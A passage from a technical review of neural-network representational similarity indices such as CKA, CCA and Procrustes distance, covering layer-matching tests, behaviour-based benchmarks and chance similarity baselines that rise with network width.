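These are upper bounds. The paper suggests that η might be doubled, which would reduce the two factors to 8 and about 4,000, and actual convergence could be faster still. But the gap between the two guarantees makes sense, because a slowly decaying spectrum leaves much of the variance in small components, which contribute little to CKA. CKA could therefore level off near 1 at widths where the Procrustes distance is still well above zero, even if the neurons in every network come from one distribution.

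Boix-Adserà and colleagues used both Procrustes distance and CKA to compare networks of many widths and depths trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On maps that place similar networks near each other, networks of the same depth looked most similar at large widths, but the maps don't show how large this trend is. Williams and colleagues found that representing such distances in two dimensions distorts them heavily, while about twenty dimensions preserve them well, so small gaps on a flat map deserve little weight.

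The width sweep by Nielsen and colleagues, which used a covariance-based distance, showed the same trend with 10 and 18 classes as with six. On these harder tasks, the accuracy filter removed networks more unevenly across widths. Of the twenty seeds trained at each width on the ten-class task, nine passed at width 32 and nineteen at width 256. On the 18-class task, ten passed at width 64 and nineteen at width 256. The comparison therefore includes roughly the more accurate half of the narrow networks but almost all of the wide ones.

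## Matching layers across seeds as a test of an index

CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance can disagree about whether wider networks learn more similar representations. Each measures something real, so computing them doesn't show which to trust. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a better test, using a case where the right answer is known in advance. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random seed, the third layer of one should be most similar to the third layer of the other. An index that usually matches it to a different layer is probably responding to something irrelevant.

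### Finding a layer's counterpart

They trained ten small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Each had eight convolutional layers, a pooling layer and an output layer, and average accuracy was 89.4%. The test leaves out the output layer, so nine layers remain. It has three steps:

1. Take one layer of one network and compute its similarity to all nine layers of a second network.
2. Count a success if the highest score belongs to the layer at the same position.
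3. Repeat this for every layer and every ordered pair of networks, and report the share of successes.

Ten networks give 90 ordered pairs and therefore 810 matches. Random guessing would succeed one time in nine, or 11.1%. The table's right-hand column gives results for transformers trained to translate, where random guessing would succeed 8.3% of the time.

| Index | Image classifiers | Transformers, lowest to highest of four positions |
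|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% | 70.5–76.5% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |
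| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3% | 80.8–95.8% |

In the image classifiers, linear CKA missed the right layer only about six times in 810. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without normalisation for the scale of each layer's activations, scored only 22.2%, presumably because a layer with large activations then looks similar to every other layer. The SVCCA figures use the recommended threshold of 0.99, and no other threshold that Kornblith and colleagues tried revealed the order of the layers.

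Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, so something must have systematically favored the wrong layers. Layer size is the likely cause. If the experimenters flattened the activations, as their remarks imply, the layers range from 16,384 columns in the first two to 64 in the pooling layer. With the 50,000 training images used in the test, the mean squared canonical correlation between unrelated layers is about p/50,000, where p is the number of columns in the wider layer. This is 0.33 for any comparison involving a first layer, but only 0.001 for two pooling layers, so a pooling layer could score higher against the other network's first layer than against its counterpart. A first layer may score highest against a narrow one, because the mean then covers only a few dimensions, which a very wide layer can easily reproduce.

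### When all layers have the same width

All layers of a Transformer are equally wide, so they don't differ in size. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had twelve sublayers, and the researchers recorded activations after each of the four operations in a sublayer. Every index did far better than chance at all four positions, and PWCCA and mean squared CCA each beat linear CKA at three of them.

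CKA's large lead at recognising layers in the image classifiers therefore does not hold in general. Much of it probably arises because CCA has trouble when layers differ in size or have many columns relative to the number of inputs. The transformer experiment eased both problems. It counted each of 75,804 tokens as an input, which gave it many times more inputs than a layer has columns. A width sweep is more like the image classifier experiment, because it plots scores from layers of very different sizes on one curve.

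The transformer results also provide some evidence in favor of using an index that is sensitive to scale. Multiplying each channel by its learned factor raised linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6% to 95.6%, while mean CCA stayed at 85.3%.

### Repeats with Procrustes distance

Two later groups added Procrustes distance to the test. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 and compared their blocks on the test images. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, used ten small convolutional networks and only 1,024 images.

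| Networks | Layers or blocks | Chance | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani | 8 | 12.5% | 94.4% | 66.0% | 12.5% (mean squared) |
| ResNet-18, Balogh and Jelasity | 8 | 12.5% | 96.1% | 19.2% | 12.5% (PWCCA) |
| ViT-Ti, Balogh and Jelasity | 12 | 8.3% | 34.8% | 18.3% | 8.3% (PWCCA) |

The CCA scores exactly equal the chance level, and Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani report a standard error of 0.0. Scores from random guessing would vary from pair to pair. A constant one in eight suggests that every layer had the same best match, which happens when all the similarity scores tie and the program takes the first. The theorem about wide layers predicts such a tie. In Kornblith and colleagues' version of this small design, even the smallest convolutional layer has 2,304 columns when flattened, so on 1,024 images every canonical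 correlation would be 1. The same would be true of flattened ViT-Ti blocks, which would have 12,480 columns against 10,000 test images.

Procrustes distance did far better in one experiment than in the other. The two experiments used different networks and may also have prepared the activations differently. Balogh and Jelasity's formula includes the norm of each layer's activation matrix. If they centred the activations without rescaling them, layers with small activations would have seemed close to every other layer, much as layers with large activations do under HSIC.

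They also tested linear regression that predicts one layer from another using the same linear map at every image position. It found the right block in ResNet-18 92.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for Kornblith and colleagues' regression. The networks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an index with reasonable invariances can still fail because of how the experimenter arranged the activations.

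The ViT-Ti result shows that equal width does not guarantee that layers will be matched correctly. This may be because each block adds its output to its input, so neighbouring blocks have very similar activations. In the translation transformers, linear CKA also had its lowest accuracy, 73.6%, when Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations just after this addition.

### Measuring a change of seed in layers

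Ding and colleagues used a related test that compares differences between seeds with those between layers. They trained five pairs of BERT base models, which are language models with twelve layers of 768 neurons, using a different seed for each model in a pair. They computed the distance from every layer of the first model to every layer in both models, then averaged over the five pairs. A layer should be fairly close to its counterpart in the other model, and further from layers at very different depths in its own model.

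Under PWCCA, layer 7 was further from its counterpart in a network trained from a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance was in between, and distinguished layers once they were four or five positions apart.

PWCCA can fail this test and still match layers well, as it did in the translation transformers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layer 7 is at a distance of 0.50 from its counterpart in the other network, 0.55 from the counterpart's neighbours and at most 0.45 from any layer of its own network. The match succeeds because the counterpart is the closest layer in the other network, but changing the seed still produces a larger distance than any change of depth. Ding and colleagues suggest that this happens because a new seed changes mostly the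 unimportant principal components, which tend to carry over from layer to layer within a single network. CCA gives these components too much weight.

### Subtracting the similarity of the images

Two layers may also look alike because the images themselves do. Early layers tend to keep similar images close together, whatever their weights. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct for this by computing a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and subtracting as much of it as possible from each layer's Gram matrix K:

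dK = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K₀, K⟩/⟨K₀, K₀⟩

Here ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, so this α makes the remainder as small as possible. The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix has. Cui and colleagues set these to zero, rescale the result and apply the usual CKA formula. The corrected index, deconfounded CKA, is invariant to rotation and uniform rescaling, like linear CKA.

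The problem shows up in the first layer of a ResNet, compared on 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two networks with weights swamped by random noise had a CKA of 0.99, while a network trained on ImageNet and a copy of it trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95. The correction lowered the first score to 0.43 and the second to 0.72, so the related pair scored higher.

Cui and colleagues compared layers across five ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds. With both ordinary and deconfounded CKA, each layer was most similar to the same layer in another network. The matching test therefore doesn't distinguish between the two indices, even though they gave the same pair of random networks scores of 0.99 and 0.43.

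The correction is relevant to the 2019 width sweep, in which similarity levelled off at fewer channels in the early layers than in later ones. The early layers are also the most likely to inherit their geometry from the images. Recomputing the curves with deconfounded CKA would show how much of the agreement in the early layers remains. It would not remove every effect of width that arises without training, because in very wide random layers the whole Gram matrix approaches a fixed one, and the correction removes only the part proportional to K₀. Cui and colleagues also caution that the effect of the inputs may not be purely additive, especially in deeper layers. The correction may remove some real agreement too, if training leads both networks to preserve distances between images.

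### Does the test assume its conclusion?

A width study measures how similar corresponding layers are in networks trained from different seeds, while the matching test is based on the assumption that they are similar. If researchers choose an index because it shows agreement between seeds, later agreement on that index is weaker evidence that the networks learned similar representations.

The test's assumption is weaker than the conclusion, though. A layer only has to be more similar to its counterpart in the other network than to that network's other layers, which could be true whether the networks share a little or nearly everything. Ding and colleagues also give a reason to expect this that doesn't depend on a similarity index. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on BERT's layers changes a lot with depth and only slightly with the seed.

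Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani provide another independent check, using a measure based on derivatives rather than a comparison of activations. It finds which small changes to an image affect a layer most, averages this over many images and compares the averages between layers. In its best setting, it found the right layer 93.8% of the time. So layers at the same position have something in common across seeds, and CKA's success is not just a product of its formula.

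This defence does not hold when the networks really differ. CKA would probably fail the matching test inside the block structure of a wide ResNet, even if its low scores between seeds described the networks correctly. The defence also does not hold when layers are redundant. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of one design eight times and found that more than half of the resulting network closely resembled its last layer. Simple classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Choosing the wrong layer among such similar ones is hardly an error.

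### Order and size

A width curve plots the size of the scores, but the matching test uses only their order, from which we can infer little about size. The constructed family of networks from the previous section is an example. Suppose each layer has one strong pattern that recurs across seeds, with a different pattern for each layer, and everything else is unrelated. Given enough inputs, a layer is then closer to its counterpart than to any other layer under CKA, mean CCA and Procrustes distance. All three indices therefore pass the test perfectly at every width, even though they disagree about the effect of width.

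One remedy is to report the margin of success as well as the number of successes. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani subtract the highest score of any wrong layer from the score of the correct one. Cui and colleagues use random networks as a baseline, and count a pair as similar only if its score exceeds the upper end of the range containing 95% of the random pairs' scores. When they compared an ImageNet network with 50 CIFAR-10 networks, deconfounded CKA separated all 50 pairs from the random ones in the fourth of eight blocks. Ordinary CKA separated none or 28% of the pairs in that block, depending on how the weights were randomised.

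A width study could use Ding and colleagues' comparison to express the difference between seeds as a number of layers of depth. If that number fell as networks widened, it would be better evidence of convergence than a rising similarity score alone. But the difference between neighbouring layers can also change with width. Where neighbouring layers become nearly identical, as in the blocks of wide ResNets, even a small difference between seeds would equal the difference across many layers.

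A similarity score still can't be read as a percentage of shared content. *Measured or Real?* reports a linear CKA of 0.924 between seeds in its CIFAR-10 experiments, but only as a measure of agreement, because nobody has calibrated CKA to measure reliability, the share of a measurement's variation that would recur if the measurement were repeated.

### From one width to several

An index that passes this test at one width may still give scores that aren't comparable across widths. The best counterargument is that the original test already involved layers of very different sizes. If the experimenters flattened the activations, the largest layer had 256 times as many columns as the smallest. Linear CKA still matched layers correctly almost every time, while mean CCA did not. An index that responded mainly to the number of columns could not have matched them so reliably.

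That rules out a large effect of layer size on CKA in those networks, but a moderate one could remain. Suppose counterparts score 0.9 and all other layers score 0.6. Layer size could raise some of the wrong scores by almost 0.3 without changing any match, but a drift of 0.2 in a width curve could account for most of the finding. The original test also used 50,000 images, while the width sweep used 10,000 and went up to 4,096 channels, so the ratio of columns to inputs was far higher in the sweep's widest networks.

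Kornblith and colleagues say that CKA finds corresponding layers in networks of different widths, but they report similarity scores for their width experiment, not matching accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the test becomes easier or harder as networks widen. The later repeats each used a single width per design. An experimenter whose sweep already has several seeds at every width can fill this gap without further training, by matching layers between seeds at each width and between narrow and wide networks, and reporting the margins next to the scores. If the scores of counterparts and of mismatched layers rose together, the curve would reflect something other than convergence between counterparts. If only the counterparts' scores rose, that explanation would be much less likely.

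## Testing indices for sensitivity and specificity against behaviour

The layer-matching test assumes that networks trained from different seeds resemble each other layer by layer. Ding and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't need this assumption, because it compares an index with what the representations can do. A good index should be sensitive, so that it responds to changes that alter what a network can do, and specific, so that it doesn't respond to other changes. If an index lacks sensitivity, its similarity scores could rise with width even though the networks' behaviour differs as much as before.

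### The procedure

To find out what a layer can do, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that receives only that layer's activations. If a linear probe can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the layer represents that distinction in a form that is easy to read out. The probe's accuracy, f, describes the layer with one number. When the question concerns the whole network, f can instead be the network's own accuracy on some set of inputs. Ding and colleagues then proceed as follows:

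1. Collect a set of representations that differ in a chosen respect, such as seed or layer.
2. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, A.
3. For every representation B in the set, compute the difference in accuracy, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the distance from A to B under the index.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the differences in accuracy and the distances.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two lists put the representations in the same order, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. Suppose the reference has an accuracy of 80% and four other layers have 79%, 75%, 70% and 60%. If the index gives their distances from the reference as 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the middle two are in the wrong order and the correlation is 0.8. The correlation depends only on order, so the same test works for indices with different scales.

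The reference is the most accurate representation because inaccurate ones can fail in different ways. Two equally accurate but weak networks may make different mistakes, and so their representations may be further from each other than either is from a strong network's.

### Deleting components from BERT

Before running the full procedure, Ding and colleagues tried a simpler test of sensitivity on the 768-neuron last layer of BERT base. They deleted the layer's principal components one after another, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the original layer and what was left. They also trained probes on the reduced layers to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

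The threshold for a large distance was the average distance between BERT models trained from different seeds. An index detects the deletion if the distance it gives exceeds this threshold.

| Index | Components deleted before it notices | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 350 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
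| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

The probe loses more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA detects the change. CKA is this insensitive because it weights components by the square of their variance. A representation can therefore lose much of its usable information and still have a CKA score with the original as high as the score between two seeds.

Whether PWCCA detects deleted components depends on which dimensions it averages over. The shortened layer lies inside the space of the original, so every canonical correlation between them is 1, and an average over the smaller number of dimensions would never detect a deletion. Ding and colleagues' formula averages over the dimensions of one chosen layer. If that is the original layer, each missing dimension counts as a correlation of zero, and the distance grows as more components are deleted.

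Deleting the smallest components first also puts CKA at a disadvantage, since it would have responded early if the largest had been deleted first. But the probe results show that small components can be useful together, at least for sentiment in BERT, so networks that share only their large components may still differ in what they can do.

### Four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues then applied the rank-correlation procedure to four kinds of variation:

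- *Layer depth.* They took all twelve layers of ten BERT base models with different seeds, and all fourteen layers of five ResNet-14 image classifiers. Probes measured what each layer could do.
- *Component deletion.* They made fourteen versions of a layer in each of ten BERT models, with between 0 and 767 components deleted, and repeated this for each of the last five layers.
- *Fine-tuning seed.* They used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, each trained further from a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The behaviour of interest was accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. For example, "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "the judge thanked the lawyer".
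- *Challenge sets.* They combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds in the smaller BERT medium and tested the models on sentences with antonyms and with numbers. They also trained 100 ResNet-14 networks from different seeds and tested them on 19 kinds of corrupted image.

The table gives the Spearman correlations, averaged over layers where a benchmark covers several.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
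|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT base | Probe: matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer, BERT base | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT base | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT base | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds, BERT medium | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
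| Both seeds, BERT medium | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | none |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | none |
| Seed, ResNet-14 | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | none |

(For corrupted images, the paper's main table prints 0.041 as CKA's Spearman correlation. Ding and colleagues' appendix shows that this number belongs to Procrustes distance and to Kendall's rank correlation, and gives 0.057 for CKA.)

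Procrustes distance has the highest average over the six language rows, 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. It comes first in only one row but is never far behind the best score, whereas CKA falls well behind on component deletion and PWCCA on layer depth.

PWCCA has no scores for the image classifiers because there were fewer images than columns in the representation matrix. In that case, a CCA score carries no information about the layers, by the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues. The missing scores limit what we can conclude about width, since most width sweeps use image classifiers. PWCCA did best on two of the language benchmarks, but those results don't show whether it would be as sensitive on the networks in the 2018 sweep.

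The correlations are also weaker when the representations differ in fewer ways. They lie between 0.76 and 0.91 when the comparison includes different layers of BERT. Depth changes both the probe's accuracy and the distance, so an index can do well by tracking depth. When only the fine-tuning seed changes, the correlations are about 0.5, and on the challenge sets none exceeds 0.25. Width studies compare networks that differ only in their training seed, where the evidence connecting the indices to behaviour is weakest.

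Ding and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failures. Accuracy varied less on the challenge sets than on HANS, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. It may also be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together. Neither explanation makes the indices more useful for comparing seeds, but if the first is right, a low correlation might partly reflect how little the models differed in accuracy.

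### When a difference between seeds is real

In the BERT layer-distance test, PWCCA looked poor because changing the seed produced larger distances than changing the layer. On the HANS benchmark, however, it had the highest average correlation of the three indices, so some of its sensitivity to the seed evidently reflects differences in how the networks behave.

The distances in this benchmark came from ordinary sentences, like those in the fine-tuning data, on which all the models performed similarly. So the representations of ordinary sentences already contained information about how a model would handle misleading ones, and an index could detect it without using any misleading sentences.

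CKA did much worse near the output than its average over layers suggests. In BERT's last layer, its correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.192, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes distance and 0.574 for PWCCA. In layers 6 and 7, CKA's correlations were slightly higher than the others, at 0.641 and 0.658. Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models to see which differences were larger than chance would produce. CKA's correlation was reliably lower than both others in layers 8 to 12, but none of the differences in the first seven layers was clear.

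Plain mean CCA, which ignores variance, did at least as well as PWCCA here, with correlations averaging 0.58 over the twelve layers. This suggests that low-variance directions carry some of the differences between seeds that affect performance on HANS, although the benchmark doesn't identify those directions.

If someone widened these models and found that CKA between seeds in the last layer rose towards 1, the wide models could still differ as much on misleading sentences as the narrow ones. This is because CKA in that layer hardly responds to whatever separates a good model from a bad one. Nobody has run this experiment, and the fine-tuned models all started from the same pretrained weights, so they differ less than networks trained from scratch. But CKA's weak response is still a good reason not to rely on it alone for the final layers.

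An index can also be too sensitive. If wide networks agree on everything that affects their behaviour but differ in thousands of directions that don't affect it, mean CCA will be low and will not show that the networks have converged. Sensitivity to seeds is useful only when the differences it detects correspond to differences in behaviour, so the procedure tests for that correlation instead of rewarding large or small distances.

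### Must an index follow behaviour?

The framework assumes that representations which differ in accuracy should be far apart, but the reverse need not hold. In the earlier survey, Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone explains the difference. Networks that behave alike can still work differently inside, so one can't generally expect measures of behaviour and of representation to correlate.

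*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found this asymmetry in experiments. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability of high functional similarity (an accuracy ratio above 0.95). But high functional similarity was also frequent between representations with low representational similarity. The result held for three families of allowed transformations, including rotations alone and rotations with rescaling.

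A low rank correlation therefore doesn't always mean that the index is poor. Ding and colleagues expect values well below 1 on any single benchmark, because an index has to reflect every important difference while f measures only one. They look for an index that does well on many kinds of behaviour.

Accuracy is also a coarse description of behaviour. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of 10,000 images could agree on every image, or they could make their mistakes on separate sets and disagree on 2,000. In both cases |f(A) − f(B)| is zero. Comparing individual predictions avoids this problem.

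Probes have a different weakness, because they can detect information in a layer that later layers don't use. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* addresses this by ablating (disabling) groups of units and measuring how the network's performance changes, which comes closer to measuring what the network relies on. It then compares how well similarity indices capture these changes with how well they capture changes in what a linear probe can decode.

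Ding and colleagues argue for keeping the indices, even though comparing behaviour directly might be simpler, because a handful of probes can miss differences that show up in other tasks. Networks with similar probe accuracy on familiar data often differed widely on unfamiliar data. An index computed from the activations could in principle reveal differences that nobody had thought to test for.

### Later benchmarks

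*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the largest later comparison, ran 24 indices through six tests on 14 architectures that process graphs, language or images. One test checks whether layers further apart in a network are less similar, and the other five use each network's final hidden layer. Two of those five compare similarity with differences in accuracy and in individual predictions, using ten networks that differ only in their training seed. The remaining three test whether an index can separate groups of networks trained with different proportions of random labels, different misleading shortcuts in the data or different amounts of data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples).

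No index was best throughout. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. Jaccard similarity, which measures what share of each input's nearest neighbours the two representations have in common, ranked first for images.

The prediction test is closest to a width study because its networks differ only in seed. For each pair of networks, it measures how far apart their output probabilities are and correlates this with their representational similarity. The table shows one example from each field, with signs arranged so that higher is better.

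| Index | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Language (BERT) | Images (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Procrustes distance, lengths not normalised | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

PWCCA did best of the three main indices on HANS, but in this BERT example it scores pairs whose predictions differ more as more similar. The two experiments used different data and different measures of behaviour, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that doing well on one benchmark doesn't guarantee doing well on another. The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether each matrix was divided by its length, and in the graph example that step changes the correlation from −0.18 to 0.63. A width study that reports "Procrustes distance"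 therefore needs to specify which version it used.

With only ten networks, small differences between these correlations mean little. The image correlations are also low for every index in the table, as they were in Ding and colleagues' challenge sets.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, obtained much higher values with 19 image models of various designs. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' decisions on 20 datasets. They tested whether pairs of models with high similarity scores on an index also made similar decisions.

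Bo and colleagues included untrained networks in their set, which probably explains part of the high correlations. Procrustes distance was especially good at telling trained networks from untrained ones, and an index can match behaviour fairly well by making that distinction alone. They say they did not fully explore finer variations such as differences in initialization. Their results therefore support using Procrustes distance and CKA for coarse comparisons, but do not show that either can rank pairs of trained networks that differ only in seed.

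Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, sorted 35 image models into families by architecture and training method and measured how well each index separated the families. Their score, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarity scores. The table compares these results with those of Bo and colleagues. RSA (representational similarity analysis) correlates two networks' matrices of dissimilarities between inputs.

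| Index | Correlation with behaviour | Separation of families (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 2.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear prediction | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| CCA | 0.22 (mean CCA) | 1.55 (PWCCA) |

Procrustes distance agrees best with behaviour, while RSA and CKA separate the families best. The CCA indices come last on both criteria. Bo and colleagues found that most measures of behaviour barely distinguish architectures, so sharp separation between families may reflect differences that don't affect what the models do. Combining all the indices raised d′ to 12.42, but we can't tell from a combined score which property of the representations changed.

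### No benchmark varies width

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of width. Ding and colleagues studied BERT models with 768 and with 512 neurons per layer, but never put both widths in the same set. ReSi includes small and large versions of several architectures and ranks the indices separately for each. Bo and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways at once.

The family test goes further by favouring indices that ignore network size. In *Measuring the Measures*, a shorter study of 35 models, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) group networks of different depth and width into families, such as small, base and large vision transformers. An index scores well if it rates members of a family as similar. The researchers acknowledge that this standard rests on human intuition. The test would be a poor way to choose an index for a width study, which needs to detect differences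 that come with size.

A suitable benchmark would train networks from many random seeds at each of several widths. For every pair of networks with the same width, it would record the similarity index and the share of inputs on which their predictions differ. It should compute the rank correlation between these two measures separately for each width, because pooling the widths would confound width with accuracy again, as in the 2018 sweep.

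Even perfect rank correlations at every width would not make scores comparable between widths. In an invented example, three pairs of narrow networks have CKA scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and disagree on 12%, 10% and 8% of images. Three pairs of wide networks score 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 and disagree on the same 12%, 10% and 8%. CKA orders the pairs perfectly at both widths, and its average rises from 0.85 to 0.96, yet the wide networks agree with each other no more often than the narrow ones. To detect this, the experimenter has to plot disagreement against the index and check whether pairs with the same score disagree equally often at every width.

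## Chance similarity that rises with width

Unrelated representations score above zero on most similarity indices, and this chance score often rises with width. How much it adds to the measured similarity at each width depends on the index, the number of inputs and how evenly each layer's variance is spread across dimensions.

### Two matrices of random numbers

Suppose X and Y are n × p matrices whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of linear CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of the squared inner products of all p² pairs of neurons, one from each matrix. Each inner product is a sum of n terms that are as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero, but its square averages n. The squares can't cancel out, so the numerator is about np².

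The denominator compares each matrix with itself. XᵀX has p diagonal entries of about n each, and their squares add up to pn². It also has about p² other entries, which behave like the inner products between X and Y and add another np². The same goes for Y, so to leading order

CKA ≈ np² / (pn² + np²) = (p/n) / (1 + p/n)

The chance score is 0.09 at p/n = 0.1, 0.5 at p/n = 1 and 0.89 at p/n = 8. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives a slightly more exact formula, p/(p + n + 1), and extends it to layers of unequal width. With 1,024 inputs and one layer fixed at width 1,024, the chance score levels off near 0.71 as the other layer widens. It approaches 1 only if both layers widen.

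Random numbers can score this high because random points in a high-dimensional space all lie at nearly the same distance from one another. Two sets of 1,000 random points in a space with 8,000 independent dimensions have nearly the same Gram matrix, although neither set contains any information about the inputs.

Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA also tends to 1 as width grows when two networks share some signal. In their construction, each neuron mixes a signal shared with its counterpart in the other network and noise of its own, so that counterparts have a correlation of ρ. With unlimited inputs, CKA is ρ². But if the number of inputs n is fixed and the width p grows, XXᵀ/p and YYᵀ/p both approach the identity matrix by the law of large numbers. The two Gram matrices therefore become the same, and CKA tends to 1 whatever the value of ρ.

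The leading-order calculation extends to this case. If b is the chance score, then CKA ≈ ρ² + (1 − ρ²)b, so chance closes a fraction b of the gap between the true similarity and 1:

| p/n | True CKA of 0 | True CKA of 0.4 | True CKA of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

If the true similarity stayed at 0.4, the measured similarity would still rise from 0.45 to 0.93. The possible error is much smaller when the true similarity is 0.9.

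### Effective dimension matters more than width

Real layers don't spread their variance evenly. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along a layer's principal components, and give both layers the same ones. The numerator of CKA becomes n(Σλ)², and each self-comparison becomes n²Σλ² + n(Σλ)². Dividing through by nΣλ² gives

CKA ≈ d / (n + d), where d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This d is the effective dimension from the CKA section, which statisticians call the participation ratio. It equals p when all the variances are equal, and falls towards 1 as a single component accounts for more of the variance. The earlier example layer, with one component holding 50% of the variance and fifty holding 1% each, has an effective dimension of 3.9. On 1,000 inputs its chance score is 0.004, compared with 0.05 for a layer with 51 components of equal variance.

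So when variance is concentrated in a few directions, those directions dominate CKA, but the concentration also limits chance similarity. If a layer gains neurons but keeps most of its variance in the same few directions, the chance baseline hardly changes. The proof that CKA tends to 1 assumes instead that every new neuron adds a new direction of equal variance.

One can compute the baseline for any pair of layers without assuming a normal distribution. Suppose we shuffle the rows of Y, so that the activations for one input in the first network line up with those for some other input in the second. Averaged over every possible order, Y's centred Gram matrix has one value all along its diagonal and another everywhere else. The average linear CKA over all orders is then exactly

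√(d_X d_Y) / (n − 1)

where d_X and d_Y are the effective dimensions of the two layers as measured on those n inputs. A width study needs only the eigenvalues of its Gram matrices to plot this baseline under its curve.

### Chance scores of the other indices

CCA rescales every direction to equal variance, so a low effective dimension doesn't reduce chance similarity. For unrelated normal data, chance similarity depends on the number of columns instead. According to random matrix theory, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated layers is about 0.6 when p/n = 0.1.

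When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated layers, mean CCA peaked near p = n and then fell roughly in proportion to n/p. The mean probably falls because it is taken over all p dimensions, while at most n − 1 canonical correlations can be above zero and the rest count as zeros. An average over only those n − 1 would stay at 1, consistent with the theorem that every canonical correlation is 1 in very wide layers.

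PWCCA rose to near its maximum once p reached about n, and stayed near it. SVCCA barely changed with width because the simulation first reduced every layer to the same small number of dimensions. This result wouldn't hold under the usual rule of keeping enough components to explain 99% of the variance, which keeps more components as a layer widens.

Procrustes distance also shrinks by chance, because a rotation in p dimensions can fit n points in many ways. Gröger and colleagues report that its baseline grows in proportion to p/n. In the normalised form, where d² = 2 − 2N, N grows faster at first. When p is well below n, XᵀY is close to a p by p matrix of independent random entries, whose average singular value gives N ≈ 0.85√(p/n). At p/n = 0.01, N is about 0.08, while CKA is only 0.01. At p = n, N is 0.75.

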